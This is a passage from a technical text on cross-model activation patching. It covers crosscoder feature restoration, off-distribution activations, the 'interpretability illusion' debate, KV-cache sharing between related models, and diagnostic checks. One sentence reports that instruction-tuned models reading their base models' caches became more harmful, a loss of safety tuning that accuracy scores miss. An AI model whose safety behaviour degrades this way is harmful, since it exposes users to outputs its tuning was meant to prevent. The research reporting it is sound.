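and ran the result through the remaining layers of the *chat* model. The starting point, with no features added, is therefore the hybrid with base states and fine-tuned upper layers. Their measure is the KL divergence of the output from that of the unmodified chat model, averaged over the chat model's own answers in 512 conversations.

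Replacing everything the crosscoder captures of the base state with its chat version reduced the divergence by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over the second to tenth tokens. Minder and colleagues also split the 3,176 most chat-specific features in half by rank. On the early tokens, adding the more specific half reduced the divergence by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by only 6%. A relatively small part of the difference between the models' states accounts for much of what the chat model's upper layers are missing, at least at the start of an answer.

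A crosscoder never reconstructs an activation exactly, and its features leave out a good deal. Minder and colleagues tested the missing part separately by adding only that part of the chat state to the base state. Over whole answers, this worked slightly better than restoring the captured part, but on the early tokens it worked much worse, with more than twice the divergence. The learned features therefore describe the start of the chat model's answers better than the rest.

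About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's tokens. When Minder and colleagues copied the full chat state at the template tokens and left base states everywhere else, the divergence was as low as with the more specific half of the features, or slightly lower. Template tokens were also important in the KV-cache experiments.

Minder and colleagues introduce the test as a way to turn the base model into a chat model with little compute, but two details of the set-up limit that interpretation. The crosscoder computes each $f_j(x)$ from both models' activations, so the experimenter still has to run the chat model's lower layers. The chat model's upper layers then process the result, so the test can't show whether the base model's own upper layers could use the restored features. Feeding $h_S$ into the base model's remaining layers would test that. It would also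 help to distinguish features that chat training created from features the base model already had and that chat training only made active in new situations, which the crosscoder can't do by itself.

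## When a spliced activation is outside the receiving model's normal range

In an ordinary run, every layer receives its input from the layers below it in the same model. A cross-model patch replaces some of that input with activations from another model. This can create an *off-distribution activation*, which is an activation, or a combination of activations, unlike any the receiving model produces on ordinary inputs. The later layers were not trained to process such activations, so the score may reflect how the model handles unfamiliar input rather than what fine-tuning changed.

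### How a splice can go wrong

The copied vector may have the wrong size. Before each attention and MLP block, and again before the output matrix, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length. Suppose that at one position the other components add up to a vector of norm 10, and one head contributes a vector of norm 2 at right angles to it. The total has norm 10.2, and normalization divides everything by that amount. If the experimenter splices in a head output of norm 8 instead, the total has norm 12.8. As a share of the normalized length, the other components keep

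$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 2^2}} = 0.98 \qquad \text{before the patch and} \qquad \frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 8^2}} = 0.78 \qquad \text{after it.}$$

The signals from the unpatched components also lose a fifth of their strength. If they favoured a wrong answer by 3 logits, the final normalization shrinks that lead to 2.4, so the margin improves by 0.6 even if the spliced head carries no information about the answer. Shrinking alone can't turn a wrong answer into a right one at this stage, so accuracy is a safer measure here than the logit margin. Earlier in the network, the same loss weakens the queries at that position. A token whose attention score exceeds another's by 3 receives 20 times the weight, but if the lead shrinks to 2.4, it receives only 11 times the weight.

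*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* points out that the normalization factor varies little between examples in trained models, so a change of this size would be unusual. Copying the whole residual stream doesn't avoid the problem. If the copied stream has twice its usual norm, each later block still adds an output of the usual size, because it reads a normalized version of the stream, and that output has half its usual influence on the sum.

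A vector of normal size may still encode its information along different directions from those the base model uses. If the base model reads the queried object along one axis and fine-tuning has rotated that axis by an angle $\theta$, the base model picks up only $\cos\theta$ of the signal. It reads half the signal at 60 degrees and none at 90 degrees. Because the fine-tuned model started from the base model, a large rotation of all features is unlikely, but the directions of single features can move, as the refusal direction did in Llama-3.1-8B.

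Even a vector with a normal size and direction can form an abnormal combination with the unpatched vectors around it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of a state at the top edge gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc, even though each coordinate is normal on its own. They prove that some swaps of this kind leave the natural region unless the region is a box aligned with the axes. A patched head creates a similar mixture, in which the copied term may indicate "drum" while the base model's own heads still write "rope".

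Small faults can build up in a long answer because each generated token becomes part of the input for the next. If a patched model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and never recovered, it would spoil 63% of 100-token answers and 95% of 300-token answers. The model can end up repeating itself in a loop, as happened in the sentence-parsing experiment. The box task avoids the problem because its answer is a single token.

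### Why success and failure are both ambiguous

Patching in both directions showed that a forward patch may fail only because the base model can't use the copied activation, and that the splice itself may cause a drop in performance after a reverse patch.

A successful patch is better evidence than a failed one, but it can still mislead if the experimenter searched many possible interventions and kept the one that worked. For example, the trained maps that joined image networks at mismatched depths gave high accuracy without showing that the two layers do the same job. A search for directions to patch can mislead in the same way.

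### Activating a pathway the model does not normally use

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain the problem with a network that has one input, three hidden units and one output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal. The unit $h_1$ is *causally disconnected* because it varies with the input but can't affect the output. The unit $h_2$ is *dormant*, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it were active.

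We patch from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ only along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which has no $h_3$ component. The two natural states are $(5, 0, 5)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$. Their difference along $v$ is $(2, 2, 0)$, so the patched state is $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$.

Copying $h_3$ would give the same output. But here the difference between the runs came from $h_1$, the patch moved part of it into $h_2$, and $h_3$ still holds its old value. In natural runs $h_2$ is never 2. An experimenter could easily conclude, wrongly, that $v$ is where the network stores its input.

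Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. They used gradient descent to search the neurons of the layer-8 MLP for a single direction that encodes the order of the two names. Patching along it between prompts with opposite orders should shift the model toward the wrong name. The score is the percentage by which the patch reduces the correct name's logit lead, so 100% means the lead has disappeared.

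| What the patch copies | Reduction of the lead |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that the down-projection reads | 13.5% |
| The part that the down-projection ignores | 0% |

Copying the entire activation slightly strengthens the right answer, but copying one direction within it removes almost half of its lead. The two parts of that direction do little separately, so most of the effect depends on combining them. Many such combinations are possible in MLP neurons because the down-projection maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neuron space have no effect on its output.

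Patching a direction in the residual stream after the same layer gave a different result. It scored 140.7%, and the part of the direction that later weights read most directly still scored 127.5%. Copying the whole stream gave a similar score, 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

The illusion in the toy network occurs only when you copy part of a vector, because copying all three units gives the natural state $(5, 0, 5)$. Prakash and colleagues copied whole head outputs, so their result doesn't have this particular weakness. The sixteen directions in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* and the restored crosscoder features are more exposed to it.

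However, patching even a whole vector from one model into another can activate a dormant unit. Suppose fine-tuning changes the hidden state of the toy network from $(x, 0, x)$ to $(x,\ 0.5x,\ x)$, which doubles the output. Copying this state into the base model recovers the full gain through a unit that the base model never uses. The patch correctly locates the improvement in the fine-tuned model, but it would be wrong to conclude that fine-tuning strengthened the pathway the base model already used.

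Checking the size of the change won't reveal a dormant pathway because, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, a patch along one direction changes the activation no more than a patch of the whole vector would. The paper instead compares the effect of a learned patch with the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. In the GPT-2 example, this comparison shows a discrepancy between 46.7% and −8%.

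### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They argue that activations in almost any network vary along directions that the next weights ignore, so a patch that includes such variation is not suspicious.

Wu and colleagues' main example applies Makelov and colleagues' test to $h_3$, the unit that carries the input to the output in the toy network. The test removes the part of a direction that the output weights map to zero and checks whether patching the rest still has an effect. For the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, the removed part is $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$ and the remaining part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When Wu and colleagues patch from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ with the remaining part alone, the output is 1.8 instead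 of 5. The test would therefore reject the direction that everyone agrees is correct.

This calculation depends on a choice of scale. Wu and colleagues keep the readable part at its reduced length, whereas the original test rescales it to length 1 before patching along that direction. With rescaling, the output is 5, the full effect, so $h_3$ passes, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion even larger. The misleading direction $v$ also passes, because a network with a single output has only one readable direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call the toy network's distinctions artificial, because rotating the hidden layer makes $v$ take the role of $h_3$.

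In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The best direction found in the MLP layers flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failed search, and report about 85% in their own study of a larger model. Makelov and colleagues had already defended a weaker standard than flipping the answer. They argued that several components contribute to this signal, so one that consistently removes half the original answer's lead matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

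Much of the disagreement is about what a patch should establish. The reply is right that the GPT-2 result is a discovery about what a model can do when someone alters its activations. But to locate a fine-tuning gain, we need to know what the fine-tuned model does on ordinary inputs. By that standard, the −8% for the whole layer is strong evidence that GPT-2 does not normally use the direction found inside it. The direction could still be part of the normal computation if another one exactly cancelled it, but Makelov and colleagues argue that this is implausible as a general explanation, because they expect to find such directions in many MLP layers.

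### How far ordinary interventions stray

Grant and colleagues measured the problem in three common methods. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations, another replaces an activation with a reconstruction from learned features, and the third copies a learned subspace. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from one another. All the patches were within single models, so the measurements don't show how far cross-model patches would be from the receiving model's natural activations.

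Divergence is harmless for claims about the output if the later layers respond exactly as they would without it. Grant and colleagues call it *pernicious* when it activates a hidden pathway and so supports a false claim about how the model works. Their example is a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or the second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to two states of class B moves both into class A. An experimenter who checked only the class would count both as successes, even though one reaches class A through the first unit and the other only through the third.

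In the same example, the average of the two natural class A states activates none of the three units, so the network doesn't assign it to class A. An average can therefore be off-distribution even when every state that went into it is normal. If mean ablation (replacing a head's output with its mean) ruins the answer, an off-distribution mean may be part of the reason, along with the missing information.

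A patch may also appear harmless on one set of prompts and cause errors on another. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context signal that can push it toward a third class. With the patched state, the network switches to that class once the signal exceeds 0.75, while with natural states it never switches below 1. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their normal range and testing it in different contexts. For the box task, these contexts could vary the number of boxes or the wording of the description.

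They also tried adding a penalty that keeps patched activations near natural ones. On synthetic data, learned subspaces with less divergence were more accurate on classes absent from training, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. But they stress that reducing divergence can still leave hidden pathways.

### When one model reads another's KV cache

Engineers can save time by splicing models together. If several fine-tuned versions of a model have to process the same document, a server can process it once and share the KV cache among them. These engineers' experiments measure how well related models can use each other's activations.

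*DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested eight pairs of models, each pair sharing a foundation model. One model processed the context, and the other, which was better at the task, answered from the first model's cache. On HotpotQA, which requires combining information from several documents, the answering model tended to lose more than half its accuracy but still generally did better than the model that supplied the cache. This suggests that it lost much of its advantage but did not break down, since a badly damaged model could easily score below the one that supplied the cache.

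Next, Liu and colleagues replaced the cache of one layer at a time. On average, only 11% of the layers lowered the score by more than 10% when their cache was replaced. These layers differed between pairs but stayed largely the same across inputs. In one pair, replacing the cache of layer 23 alone changed the score by more than 50% on many questions.

Recomputing only the critical layers is not enough. To recompute a layer after layers that use the borrowed cache, the answering model has to start from the other model's residual stream, and the mismatch affects every later layer. For one pair, the critical layers were 16 to 18, 20, and 25 to 27, which required three such starts. Recomputing all the layers from 16 to 27 required only one and gave a much lower error. But this also meant recomputing five more layers, so the improvement can't all be attributed to having fewer starts. *LRAgent*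 (2026), which reimplemented the method for comparison, recomputed 11 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The losses depend on the models and tasks. Loos and Eberle cite an experiment in which ordinary LoRA models for question answering and mathematics lost only a few points when they read the base model's cache. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) transferred caches directly between five pairs of related checkpoints and found enough changes in the answers to recommend testing cache reuse on the intended questions.

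Measuring accuracy may also fail to reveal a loss of safety. Lin and colleagues (2026) had instruction-tuned models answer from their base models' caches. According to Loos and Eberle's summary, most of the models became more harmful, and borrowed values mattered more than borrowed keys, so what the heads copied was more important than where they attended. The base model's cache may have lacked a signal that instruction tuning had added, as in the reverse patches that removed fine-tuned dispositions. This could happen even if the cached activations were within the receiving model's normal range.

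### What makes trouble likelier

Full fine-tuning can move a model further from its base than LoRA can, because it can change every weight in any direction. When Loos and Eberle trained Qwen2.5 to answer in German, the most aggressive full fine-tuning reduced the share of German answers after a forward patch to 21%. A full-rank update of only the matrices that LoRA normally adapts gave 41% at the same learning rate. LoRA can also lead to a low share. At a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-4}$, a LoRA checkpoint three quarters of the way through training gave 32%, and the training later became unstable.

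These low figures fit Loos and Eberle's view that the cache carries little of the behaviour in such models, but they would also appear if the base model couldn't read the cache. A lower rank did not make transfer easier either. The share of German answers was 68–70% at rank 1 and 94–99% at ranks of 16 and above. Additional epochs had a smaller effect than a higher learning rate on how well the German behaviour survived a reverse patch, even though longer training gives the models more time to diverge.

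Patching many sites at once adds risk if they are scattered through the network. Copying the whole residual stream after one layer joins the two models at a single point, whereas copying 56 heads across many layers mixes their activations wherever a copied output is combined with the base model's own. The layers in between process this mixture, and later patches then insert activations that the source model computed without the mixture.

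Chat templates add to the risk even when the tokens line up. Much of the effect of fine-tuning often appears at the special tokens, so the base model's states can be least reliable at the positions most worth patching. When Zhou checked his use of raw prompts, the interaction was +1.51 logits after text that the instruction-tuned models had generated in their own way and +1.49 after the base models' text, both close to his main result of +1.68.

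### Checks and what each one rules out

A self-patch can't detect any of these problems, because a model's own activation is always in its normal range. Other checks can each exclude a particular explanation:

| Check | What a good result rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Norms and distances | An unusually large or remote state | A dormant pathway within the normal range |
| Interpolation | An effect that appears only at one exact strength | A smooth effect through an unused pathway |
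| Fitted rotation | One rotation of the whole space | Changes to individual features or their scale |
| Signed permutation | An effect of magnitude alone | A real direction with a misleading effect |
| Random vector of equal size | Sensitivity to any disturbance | Sensitivity to certain directions |
| Unrelated task | General damage or general improvement | Damage confined to the task |
| Generated text | Loops and loss of coherence | A fluent answer produced in an unnatural way |

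Norms and distances need a baseline, such as the spread among the receiving model's own states on different prompts. It is best to measure both the copied vector and the whole residual stream after the patch, and to repeat the measurements a few layers later, because a combination of activations may look normal at the patched layer but become unusual in later ones.

Interpolation moves gradually from the receiving model's activation to the source model's:

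$$a_t = (1 - t)\,a^R + t\,a^S, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

If the logit margin rises steadily with $t$, the base model probably responds gradually to the difference. If it rises and then falls, the copied vector may point in a useful direction but be too large. A sudden jump could come from a unit that becomes active only past some threshold. The intermediate points can also be unnatural, like the average in Grant and colleagues' example, so a dip in the middle is hard to interpret.

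To test for a rotation, the experimenter looks for the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that best aligns the two models' activations after subtracting their means:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \sum_i \left\| Q\,(a_i^S - \bar a^S) - (a_i^R - \bar a^R) \right\|^2$$

Zhou fitted such a matrix on half of each model pair's prompts and repeated his experiment on the other half. The interaction was 1.609 logits before alignment and 1.615 after, so a single rotation can't explain why the instruction-tuned upper layers work less well on base states. An orthogonal matrix preserves length and transforms the whole space the same way, so it can't correct a difference in scale or a single feature that moved separately from the rest.

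A signed permutation shuffles a vector's entries and flips some of their signs, which keeps its length but scrambles its direction. In Zhou's test, the scrambled version's effect was 0.31 times as large as the real one. The vector's length alone therefore doesn't account for the full effect, but 0.31 is far from zero, and a patch with a similarly small effect would be hard to distinguish from a disturbance. In a further test, swapping the condition labels did not reproduce the direction of the effect ($p = 0.00005$).

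Zhou also varied the depth of the cut between the models. The average interaction was 1.67 logits at 40% of the depth, peaked at 1.80 at 50%, and fell to 0.34 when only the final block came from the other model. It was positive for all five pairs at every cut, which rules out a fault at one badly chosen layer. Zhou claims only that these checks exclude several simple explanations of his result, not that they make a hybrid run natural.

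A random vector of equal size is a weak control. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with any given direction is typically about 1/64 in magnitude, so it barely affects the features the model uses. An activation from another prompt is a stricter control because it lies in directions the model does use. Patching random heads instead tests whether the chosen heads are special.

An unrelated task can reveal an effect that does not show up in the main score, as the science questions did in the experiment on bad medical advice. Laubrock's overshooting hybrids are a reason to choose an unrelated task that is about as difficult for the model as the main task.

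For longer answers, someone has to read the patched model's output. Loos and Eberle also used an automatic filter, which flagged an answer if a string of up to 40 characters repeated at least five times in a row at the end, or if the last stretch contained too few distinct words. Researchers can run such a filter on every answer, but it can't detect a fluent reply that ignores the question.

In the box experiment, reading the generated text would add little, because the answer is one word and Llama-7B reached the fine-tuned models' accuracy. It would be more useful to check the size of the copied outputs. Together, Goat's 56 Value Fetcher outputs could increase the residual stream's norm at the last token and so weaken the signals from Llama-7B's own heads, including any that promote a wrong object. Measuring the norm before each later layer, with and without the patch, would show whether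 it increases. Rescaling each copied output to the norm of the one it replaces would then test whether the gain remains without the change in size.
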